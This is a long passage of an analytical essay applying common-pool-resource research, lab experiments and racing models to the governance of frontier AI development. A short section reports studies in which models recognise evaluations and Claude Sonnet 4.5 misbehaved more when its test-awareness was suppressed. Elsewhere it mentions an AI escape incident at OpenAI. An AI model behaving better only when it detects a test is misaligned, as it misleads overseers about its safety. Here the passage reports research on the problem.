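Edella Schlager, William Blomquist and Shui Yan Tang compared fisheries, irrigation systems and groundwater basins in *Mobile Flows, Storage, and Self-Organized Institutions for Governing Common-Pool Resources* (1994). They asked whether each resource moves and whether users can store it. Fish move, and a crew that leaves some in the sea can't tell whether they will still be there next week. It also can't tell whether a poor catch comes from overfishing, bad weather or a change in migration. Groundwater moves slowly, and the basin stores whatever people don't pump, so a measuring line down a well shows roughly how much is left.

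Fishers mostly agreed on where, when and with what gear to fish, since a boat in the wrong place is easy to spot. Groundwater users were more willing to limit the total amount they took. In the Raymond Basin near Los Angeles, as Ostrom describes in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a court asked state engineers how much water the users could safely pump. The engineers found that the users were pumping about a third more than that. Nearly all the users then agreed to cut back in proportion, and an official measured and reported what each one took.

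A stock can also look healthy while it shrinks. Cod off Newfoundland crowded together as their numbers fell, so trawlers kept catching many. Government scientists relied partly on those catches and overestimated the stock for years, until Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

### A pool of unknown size

David Budescu, Amnon Rapoport and Ramzi Suleiman studied uncertain stocks in laboratory work that includes *Common Pool Resource Dilemmas under Uncertainty* (1995). Each member of a group asks for part of a shared pool. If the requests total no more than the pool, everyone gets what they asked for, and otherwise nobody gets anything. The players know only the smallest and largest possible pool sizes and that every size in between is equally likely.

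The table shows what five players would do if each cared only about their own average winnings. The pool averages 500 points in every row.

| Possible size of the pool | Total requests | Chance the pool is large enough | Best total for the group | Chance at that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 500 | 500 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| 455 to 545 | 455 | 100% | 455 | 100% |
| 250 to 750 | 625 | 25% | 375 | 75% |
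| 0 to 1,000 | 833 | 17% | 500 | 50% |

In the second row, each player asks for 91 points. Asking for one more would gain a point but carry a 1 in 90 chance of losing the 91, which isn't quite worth it. If the range is any wider, asking for a little more is worth the risk, and all five players do so. The last row has the same odds as the pasture with an unknown limit described earlier.

As predicted, people asked for more as the range of possible pool sizes widened, even though the average size stayed the same, and their groups overdrew the pool more often. They also tended to guess that the pool was larger when they knew less about it. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, which reviews such experiments, finds the same pattern of overuse when people don't know where a resource will collapse. The studies it cites have conflicting results on whether giving people the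 exact odds helps.

### Uncertainty about the threshold and about the damage

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how uncertain a threshold can be before cooperation breaks down. They had 500 students in Magdeburg play in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. The players first announced non-binding pledges and then decided once how many chips to buy. A computerised wheel picked the threshold after they had decided.

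The group has only 100 cheap chips, so reaching a threshold of about 150 takes expensive ones. Suppose the threshold lies between 145 and 155 and the group is about to buy 155 chips. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up the €0.05 it would have paid him, a net gain of €0.95. But the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 10 percent, which costs him €1.50 on average, so he buys the chip.

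If the threshold lies between 140 and 160 chips, one missing chip adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A player's expected loss from withholding that chip is €0.75, less than he saves, so he keeps his money. The others do the same, although each would finish with €32 if the group bought 160 chips and only €16 if nobody bought any. Cooperation can last only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips, because a wider range changes the game from a Stag Hunt to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

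| Threshold | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One group lowered the risk by 7% | 18% |

Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect. If the €15 loss became an even chance of €10 or €20, a missing chip would still cost the player in the 145-to-155 game €1.50 on average. In the experiments reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), groups kept cooperating when they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, but not when they didn't know where it would begin. Barrett had predicted this result in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2012).

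The average size of the damage does matter. Doubling the loss to €30 would double the widest range that cooperation can survive, to about 32 chips. Evidence that an AI disaster would be worse than developers think could therefore make up for some uncertainty about when it would happen. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual damage.

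The students knew the exact range and the odds within it. AI developers know neither, so their position is probably worse than the one in the bottom row of the table, unless the loss they fear is also very large compared with what they would give up.

### A safety margin without a unit

To measure the safety margin, developers would need scales for capability and safety knowledge, and a way to compare the two. Only the capability scale exists, and it is rough. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

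METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. In March, a correction to its method had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. The best public measure of capability therefore became least reliable for frontier models, the ones developers most need to measure.

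Harder tasks would extend the scale, but they wouldn't show when a system becomes dangerous. A horizon of 100 hours might be safe for a model that reliably does what its makers intend and disastrous for one that doesn't. Developers set their own danger levels for areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but these levels don't provide a common unit of measurement, and they're a poor measure of progress in safety research.

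Another problem with tests of a model's behaviour is that the model may recognise them. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), had models sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Anthropic's September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

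Those models are old by the standards of late 2026, and more capable ones are probably better at detecting tests. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the margin will look larger than it is, as the cod stock did. Researchers can check for this by examining a model's internal workings or making tests more realistic, but neither method yet gives a number that rival companies would have to accept.

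### What outsiders can see of a rival

A rival's hardware is much easier to see than its safety margin. A few companies design and make nearly all advanced chips, and a large data centre needs buildings, cooling equipment and a power supply that are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI estimates data centre capacity from satellite images and building permits.

The count still has large gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had built software that could show roughly where its chips were, but customers could choose whether to install it.

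Hardware also gives only a loose idea of what a developer can do with it. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after two years an unchanged data centre could do work that previously required one eight times as large. Outsiders cannot tell whether a data centre's chips are training a new model, testing an old one or serving customers, and they cannot see a finished model that the company uses only internally.

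Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check how developers train AI models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training and check whether the results matched the snapshots. They would also have to track who owned the chips, so that nobody could assemble a large number of them in secret.

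In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, described six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale development, but that some of the technology had yet to be built or stress-tested. The tools were still missing in 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement that, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urged the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

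Verifying compute could therefore support a limit on hardware sooner than a limit on capability. Secrecy has often hindered arms control too. A threat to sabotage a rival's project would depend on detecting that project in time.

### How long a rival can race in secret

In one version of the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh hide each firm's newest work from its rival. An AI model brings in profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed monitoring lag, *L*. Both firms start by advancing at the rate of safety progress, *g*, and each will race forever once it sees that the other has sped up.

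When a firm secretly races, its rival keeps pacing for a lag of *L* units of time. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap of (1 − *g*)*L* that has opened. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more valuable but doesn't change the value of honest pacing. The longest lag at which pacing can last is the one at which the two values are equal.

With the values used earlier and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is again worth 0.4. Their formula gives the value of cheating as

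0.417 − 0.072*e*^(−2.4*L*),

where *e* is again 2.718. Cheating is worth 0.345 when the rival notices at once, the same as open racing. It reaches 0.4 at a lag of about 0.61, so pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than that.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

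The lag matters only at intermediate hazards, and most near the bottom of that range. At lower hazards a firm would race even if its rival saw everything, and at higher ones it prefers to pace even if its rival sees nothing.

If the discount rate again represents 10 percent a year, a lag of 0.61 is about 18 years. It is that long because a lone racer's profits in this example grow by less than 7 percent a year. A secret head start would be worth far more in an industry that changes as fast as AI, and the limit would be correspondingly shorter.

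Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag by reporting on AI models before release. Anthropic's offer to admit such evaluators would help its rivals trust it, but Anthropic could not trust them until they admitted evaluators too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an internal system is also assumed to be harmless until its developer deploys it, which the attack on Hugging Face contradicts.

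*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop for good, where each learns of the other's stop after a random delay. In its example, with values measured against current profit, racing forever is worth 1.18. Stopping first is worth 0.74 if the rival never notices and 10 if it notices and stops at once. Because a joint stop is worth so much, stopping first is better than racing forever as long as the average delay is below 15 units of time. With a longer average delay, both firms can end up racing until a disaster happens.

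Fifteen units would be 15 years at a discount rate of 10 percent, but the example also assumes a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year of racing. The example shows how the limit arises, but it can't be used to estimate how much delay AI developers could tolerate.

Faster detection can also do harm if the firms barely trust each other. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational and would ever stop at only about 8 percent. If the average detection delay is above about 2.3 units, the firms can still agree to stop together on a set date. With a shorter delay, each prefers to keep racing on that date and wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56 units. In this example, the problem arises only if each firm puts the chance of a rational rival between roughly 7 and 12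 percent. Above that range, faster detection helps.

### When it is dangerous to know how close a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster can become more likely when teams know each other's skill, but they assumed that the best-performing team always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead modeled a contest in which the better performer is only more likely to win, and found that this knowledge can make disaster less likely.

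Each of two states again gives up some performance when it takes precautions. A one-unit lead in performance multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e*^*m*, where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when both states know each other's capability and enmity is 0.9.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Equally capable | One state ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
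| 2.5 | 11% | 8% |
| 6 | 63% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 4% |

Equally capable states each choose precautions of 2/(*m* × enmity), or 0.37 when *m* is 6. If a lead is decisive, both states drop nearly all their precautions when they learn that they are level. If they learn instead that they are far apart, the leader can take complete precautions because it will probably win anyway.

States that know only their own capability can't adjust in this way. A weak state cuts its precautions in case its rival is weak too, even though the rival may already be too far ahead to catch. Openness makes the race safer when leads matter little, because the benefit of revealing a large gap outweighs the harm of revealing a small one, but secrecy can be safer when leads are decisive. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the safer option changes at an *m* of about 6. States that don't know even their own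 capability are never in more danger than states that know only their own, but every AI developer knows something about its own capability.

Their historical cases suggest that openness can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the American Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had 4. Openness might have slowed that race. But the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 pushed the United States, a close rival, to hurry, and the first American satellite followed about four months later.

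It is uncertain whether AI is above or below the switch. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft of the same work, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) suggest that a lead is more decisive if progress comes from adding compute to known methods than if it depends on finding new ones. Gan's figures can be used for a rough check. At an *m* of 6, a state that drops all its precautions multiplies its odds by about 400. In Gan's baseline, a developer would need a lead of 80 months to multiply its odds by as much. Openness would therefore make the race safer unless skipping all safety work saved nearly seven years. But Gan assumes the strength of the contest, and a lead could become much more decisive if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

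Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that the race is more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because safety is then a public good and each state leaves some of it to the other. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about anyone's capability take only 55 percent of the precautions they would take if only the winner's counted, provided they would have taken less than complete precautions in that case.

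States in this model choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. Openness is therefore most useful while developers still have time to respond, and most dangerous near the end of a close race, when a small lead decides the winner. An evaluator inside each company could reduce this conflict by reporting whether the company was keeping to a common limit, but not how capable its newest model was. This would work better for a limit on compute than for one on capability, because rivals could infer how capable a company's model was from a report that it had stopped at a capability limit.

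## Ostrom's design principles tested on the AI industry

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had managed a shared resource themselves, without selling it to one owner or handing it to a government. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes mountain pastures in Switzerland, village forests in Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines that their users had run for at least a century, and in the oldest case for about a thousand years. It also describes fisheries, irrigation projects and groundwater basins where users had failed to agree. By comparing these cases, Ostrom identified eight design principles that the long-lived systems shared. If frontier developers met these principles, they might be able to protect the safety margin without a single owner or a world government.

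### One fishery that worked and two that failed

In the 1960s, fishers at Alanya, on Turkey's southern coast, crowded the best sites and set their nets so close together that they blocked fish from reaching one another's nets. Over about 15 years they worked out a remedy. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* describes it as it stood between 1976 and 1978, when about 100 fishers worked from 45 small boats.

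Every September the fishers met in a coffee house, listed the named fishing sites and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, when the fish turned back and the boats began moving west. This gave everyone an equal turn at the best sites. If there were more boats than sites, some drew blanks and waited their turn.

A fisher who took the wrong site would soon meet the person whose turn it was, so the system needed no patrols. Anyone who broke the rotation faced social sanctions and sometimes threats of violence. The mayor and the police held a copy of the agreement, but it was not legally binding, and Ostrom rated the arrangement as fragile. The agreement assigned fishing sites but did not limit the total catch, so Alanya is better evidence that users can end a wasteful fight than that they can conserve a fish stock.

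At Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, also in Turkey, fishers never established effective rules. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Ostrom's book, both places had many fishers with different interests. Small boats clashed with large operators at Bodrum, and growing demand for fresh fish drew more boats to Izmir. The national government did not limit licences or enforce its own ban on trawlers near the shore. The crews overfished and the profits disappeared. Alanya had the same national government, so weak government enforcement can't fully explain these failures.

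### Agreements and fines in the laboratory

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people can keep an agreement that no outsider enforces. In the basic game, each of eight players repeatedly divides tokens between a safe activity that pays 5 cents a token and a shared resource that pays less per token as the group invests more in it.

If the group invests *X* tokens in the resource, it receives 23*X* − *X*²/4 cents. Its gain over the safe activity is 18*X* − *X*²/4 cents, which peaks at 324 cents with 36 tokens and falls to zero at 72. A player who invests *x* of those tokens gains *x*(18 − *X*/4), so a selfish player keeps investing until 18 − *X*/4 − *x*/4 = 0. With eight identical players, *X* is 8*x*, so each invests 8 tokens. The group therefore invests 64 tokens and gains 128 cents, about 40 percent of the maximum.

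Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarises what people did in this series of experiments.

| What players could do | Tokens each | Share of the possible gain | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invest | 10 | 37% | – |
| Only invest | 25 | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Nearly 100% | 5% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fine each other | 25 | 39% before the cost of fines | – |
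| Talk once, then fine each other | 25 | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fines | – |
| Agree on their own limits and fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Make such an agreement, but did not | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Talking helped players a great deal, even though they made their decisions in private and learned only the group's total. Standard game theory predicts that talking will change nothing, since nobody has to keep a promise. When the total was too high, players scolded the unknown cheat, who usually stopped. Players with 25 tokens could do more damage than those with fewer, and they broke more promises. This is a bad sign for AI, where developers' compute is growing quickly.

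Fines alone did little. Players paid to fine those who had invested too much, but some of those fined took revenge on whoever had invested least, and the cost of the fines wiped out the gains. A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that fines did not improve cooperation, while agreements did.

Only six groups had the chance to write their own agreements. The four that did achieved 93 percent of the best possible result, compared with 56 percent for the two that didn't. This gap probably overstates the effect of the agreements, because the two groups without one may have contained less cooperative people to begin with.

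### What the field evidence shows

The most thorough check of the principles is *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás rated 91 studies on how well each supported the principles, from 1 (very little) to 5 (very well), and the average was 3.73. Nine mostly theoretical papers averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

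They also recorded which principles each of 77 cases met and whether users had managed the resource successfully. They split three of the principles into two parts each. The table gives the share of cases that succeeded, calculated from their counts.

| Principle | Where it was present | Where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries: users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries: resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
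| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help to write the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitoring | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors who answer to the users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government accepts the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
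| Nested levels | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every principle is associated with success, but the table doesn't show which caused which. A healthy fishery can afford guards and meetings, while a collapsing one may lose both. Poor conditions can also lead a community to adopt a principle. A study of 95 Indian forests, cited by Cox and colleagues, found that forests were in worse condition where villages employed guards, apparently because villages hired them after the forest had deteriorated. Many case reports also didn't cover some of the principles. Ostrom herself was unwilling in 1990 to call the principles necessary for success. They describe what lasted, so an industry that meets few of them has reason to worry, though meeting them all would not guarantee success.

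### Who belongs, and what the rules limit

The closest thing AI has to a common agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. According to Gan, it calls for four layers of protection at each company: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not cover how fast companies develop AI.

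With **clear boundaries**, fishers who hold back know that a stranger won't take what they leave. At Alanya, the September list settled who could use the main sites. The dozen or so frontier AI developers are easy to name, but nobody can refuse a new one. The accord covers the chip designer Nvidia and the five American developers on NDTV's list (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), but none of the six Chinese ones. The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, which it presumes pose a systemic risk, but it doesn't limit the number of such developers. The resource has no clear boundary either, since nobody can measure the safety margin. The AI industry partly meets this principle.

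Some scholars whom Cox and colleagues review think Ostrom's boundary principle is too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for example, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go. But the critics don't recommend open access, and even a flexible group of AI developers would need some way to refuse newcomers.

**Rules that fit local conditions** follow the way the resource behaves. Alanya's fishing boats changed direction when the fish did. A rule that fitted the safety margin would slow capability development when the margin shrank and relax when safety research caught up, but no such rule exists. Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one. This would be easy to understand and fairly easy to check, which Ostrom found typical of rules that users write themselves. But a fixed wait wouldn't change with the size of the margin, and it was still a proposal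 in December.

This principle also requires that people benefit in proportion to what they contribute. In the Peruvian irrigation system of Huaynacotas, farmers do maintenance work in proportion to the land they water. A developer that spends heavily on safety gets no larger share of the market in return. The accord calls for some safety work from companies but includes no way to share the cost. The principle is absent as a limit on development.

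### Who writes the rules

**Participation in rule-making** lets people who know the resource change rules that don't work. It also seems to make them more willing to comply, judging by the laboratory groups that chose their own fines. Garrido-Merchán considers this the principle that most clearly separates a commons from a company, where owners make the rules, and from a regulated industry, where the law sets them.

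The accord's signatories have this power, since they will meet regularly to set safety standards. Chinese developers do not take part. Employees have influence but no vote. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement on verification that more than 1,300 of them signed in 2026, did not oblige their employers or the government to do anything. The principle is therefore met for almost nobody outside a handful of American companies.

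Giving every developer a say in the rules wouldn't by itself make the rules good. Some critics of Ostrom worry that the most powerful users can decide everything even when others formally participate. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is a version of this worry, and a standards group made up of the five largest American developers does little to address it.

### Watching one another

**Monitoring** has its strongest support when the monitors are users or answer to them, as they did in 28 of Cox and colleagues' cases, 27 of which succeeded. In Nepal's Jylachitti Forest, households hired, paid and supervised two guards. In the nearby Dhulkhel Forest, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers did not supervise them, and people were beginning to take too much wood. *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize's summary of Ostrom's work for general readers, reports that insiders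 monitor and enforce rules better than outsiders.

Sam Altman has pledged that OpenAI will match Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). These embedded evaluators could see far more than anyone outside the companies, but the pledges don't make them answerable to other developers. Gan notes that the accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audits. Anthropic could therefore learn nothing about whether OpenAI was racing, even if OpenAI's evaluator was excellent.

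The AI industry partly meets Ostrom's monitoring principle. To come closer to the monitoring that worked in the forests, developers would need to have a common rule, choose the evaluators together, and receive their reports on whether each company was following it.

### Penalties and disputes

**Graduated sanctions** allow for mistakes because they begin with a reproach or a small fine and become harsher for serious or repeated offences. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a single breach makes both firms race forever. If inspectors raised a false alarm in 5 percent of years, that threat would have a 40 percent chance of ending restraint within ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even if nobody cheated. Ostrom reports that players in laboratory experiments punished cheats but did not retaliate permanently.

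AI developers face no graduated penalties for going too fast. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy in which it had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's rivals had no say in the change and no way to penalise the company for it.

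A conditional promise can still be a good one, since Ostrom found that many people will hold back if they trust others to do the same. But Anthropic made its promise depend on its lead, not on what its rivals do. If two developers were level and both had this policy, neither would have to pause, even if each was willing to stop if the other did. The delay to its next model in November shows that Anthropic may still hold back when its policy doesn't require it to.

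The European Union has the strongest penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. These graduated steps enforce duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but they don't limit how fast a developer that fulfils those duties may go. The industry therefore partly meets Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions for safety procedures, but has no sanctions for speed.

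The accord's lack of penalties may matter less than it seems. Gan argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. Game theorists similarly predicted that people would break the agreements they made in laboratory experiments, but people kept most of them. Gan could still be right about AI developers, because the prize in AI is vastly larger. The accord doesn't test this, because its signatories made no promise about speed. Gan expects that writing the accord's four layers into law would leave the race as it is, because none of them covers speed.

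**Dispute resolution** keeps a quarrel over one breach from destroying the arrangement. In Valencia, a water court of farmers' elected representatives meets every Thursday outside the cathedral and usually settles cases on the spot. At Chilika Lake in India, where traditional fishing communities had no effective way to settle their conflict with newcomers, four people were shot during violence in 1999.

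AI developers lack the conflict-resolution mechanisms that Ostrom's principles call for. A developer that suspects a rival of breaking its word can only complain to the press or race ahead itself. A court can hear a case about a contract or a stolen secret, but not about an unwritten promise to go slowly. The companies' standards meetings could hear such complaints, but the accord doesn't give them that role. Governments took a small step in September 2026, when the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

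### Permission from above, and levels that connect

**The right to organise** means the government doesn't overturn the users' own rules. In the 1950s and 1960s, many developing countries nationalised their forests and water. Local limits lost their legal force, and the governments lacked the money and staff to replace them. According to Ostrom, this often turned a resource with working rules into one that was open to all in practice. She also cites a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, in which farmers' own systems of mud, rock and sticks produced better harvests than modern concrete ones run by government agencies.

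For AI developers, the main obstacle is competition law. An agreement among rivals to delay better products looks much like a cartel, and customers have good reason to want protection from cartels. Jonathan Adler's *Conservation Through Collusion* (2004) describes the same problem in fishing, where American antitrust law can block agreements to limit the catch because a smaller catch also raises the price.

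Ostrom's principle of a right to organise is partly met for safety standards and doubtful for limits on speed. Even for safety standards, Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the signatories' regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Amodei wants an antitrust waiver, while Altman says companies can begin without one. Because President Trump opposes a slowdown, companies would take some risk by going ahead without a waiver.

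**Nested levels** let small groups handle what they understand best while larger bodies deal with problems that cross the groups' borders. Irrigation systems often have one organisation for each branch canal and another for the main canal. This principle has some of the weakest support in Cox and colleagues' review, where the result is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The AI industry partly meets this principle. It has several levels of governance, but they don't support each other as canal organisations do. Companies have their boards and internal policies, and the accord sits above them. There are also state laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, and European law. At the top, the United States and China agreed in September to a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. State legislation can affect what a company does in that state, but not how fast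 DeepSeek trains its next model in China. The European Commission doesn't enforce the accord, and the dialogue sets no limit that a lower level could apply.

The AI industry does not fully meet any of the principles. That would be alarming in an old fishery, but the attempt to pace AI began only in September 2026, and Alanya's fishers needed about 15 years. AI developers may not have that long. In Gan's scenario, the most dangerous stretch of development takes 18 months at full speed.

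### People outside the agreement

*Governing the Commons* covers only resources that lie within a single country and that between 50 and 15,000 people depend on. The users can seriously harm each other, but they can't do major harm to outsiders or form a cartel that controls the market price. AI development is international, most of the people it could harm don't work for AI companies, and a group of frontier developers would control much of their market. Ostrom's principles might still help, but she deliberately excluded cases like this.

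The most serious problem is the effect on outsiders. Fishers who protect their fish also protect their own living, so a rule that is good for them is often good for their village. AI developers could meet all eight principles and still agree on a pace that suited them but endangered everyone else. They could also agree to go too slowly, which would delay new medicines for patients who are waiting for them.

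Governments can speak for some of the outsiders, but only some governments have any influence. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the gap between countries that develop frontier AI and those that mostly use it has helped limit safety cooperation to a few decision-makers. A country without its own AI developer cannot offer to slow its research in exchange for a say. Its best hope may be to join other countries in acting as one large market, as the members of the European Union do.

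### Learning without a second lake

Ostrom thought of every new rule as an experiment that might fail, which is sensible when there are many fisheries. Suppose any set of rules has an even chance of working. If ten villages each try a different set, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9 percent, and the other villages can copy it. If the whole world shares one safety margin, it can try only one set of rules at a time. That set has a 50 percent chance of working, and if it fails, there may be no survivors to adopt a better one.

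The laboratory players also learned by investing too much. They put more into the resource until returns fell, cut back, and put in more once returns recovered. Players in the basic game kept repeating this cycle. AI developers have no falling returns to respond to.

Smaller accidents could warn developers, as a falling yield warns people who share a resource. The Hugging Face attack and the escape at OpenAI, for example, gave developers a chance to learn before anything irreversible happened. But developers, like the players, may slow down after each accident and speed up again when things are calm. They also can't learn this way if the first serious accident is irreversible.

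Different countries can still try different rules for audits, reporting or penalties and see which work. These experiments are safe as long as they concern procedures, but a country that tried having no limit on the speed of AI development would expose everyone else to the risks too.

### A small group that meets often

The usual reply is that AI has a great advantage over most fisheries because a dozen developers can know each other, notice who is missing from a meeting and remember who broke a promise. The laboratory groups had only eight people, mostly strangers, and talking was enough to bring those with 10 tokens close to the best possible result. The heads of the leading American companies know each other well, and they deal with each other every time one of them releases a model.

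A small group may also contain a member with enough at stake to act alone. Blomquist and colleagues discuss such groups, which economists call privileged. Suppose a safety project costs $3 billion and saves the developers $20 billion in expected losses. If twelve developers share the benefit equally, each gains about $1.7 billion and none will pay for the project alone. If one of them instead receives a fifth of the benefit, it gains $4 billion and will pay for the project even if the others contribute nothing. Unequal stakes can therefore help to produce safety research. They help less with pacing, because a developer that slows down alone also loses ground to its rivals. If the project also cost that developer $2 billion in expected prizes, its total cost of $5 billion would exceed its gain, and it would not fund the project.

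Inequality also makes it harder to agree on a rule. Suppose the leader has reached level 100 and a follower level 80. If both must halve their speed, the follower stays behind for longer. If nobody may go beyond 100 until safety research catches up, the follower can reach 100 too, and the leader loses its advantage. The leader will prefer the first rule and the follower the second, even if both want a slowdown. Alanya's fishers could avoid this dispute by giving every boat a turn at every site, but AI developers can't take turns being ahead.

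Each breach also matters more when there are few developers. The laboratory players broke between 5 and 13 percent of their promises when they could only talk, and their groups still did well because one greedy player took only a little from the rest. If twelve developers broke their promises independently at the lower rate, the chance that all twelve complied at any one time would be 54 percent. At the higher rate, it would be 19 percent. Compliance at these rates would be good enough to protect a fishery, but not to prevent a disaster that a single developer can cause.

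The reply is therefore strongest for rules that still work after an occasional breach, such as sharing safety findings or reporting accidents. It is also stronger for the American companies than for the industry as a whole. Their executives will meet regularly under the accord, but no one from DeepSeek or Alibaba will take part, and the new dialogue with China is between governments.

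## How far the AI race resembles an arms race between states

The American and Chinese governments distrust each other's power, so many people compare their competition over AI to an arms race, in which each side builds more weapons in response to the other's. Ostrom's fishers, by contrast, competed for fish but did not fear that their neighbours would invade.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race has two:

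d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' stocks of arms, and the left-hand sides show how fast those stocks grow. The constants *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while *α* and *β* measure how far the cost of its own arms holds it back. Grievances, *g* and *h*, are positive for a resentful country and negative for a contented one. (Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier models.)

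Arms levels stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero, at *x* = (*βg* + *kh*)/(*αβ* − *kl*) and *y* = (*lg* + *αh*)/(*αβ* − *kl*). This balance is stable if *αβ* is greater than *kl*, meaning costs restrain the two countries more than fear drives them. Suppose two identical countries start with no arms, with *α* = *β* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 10.

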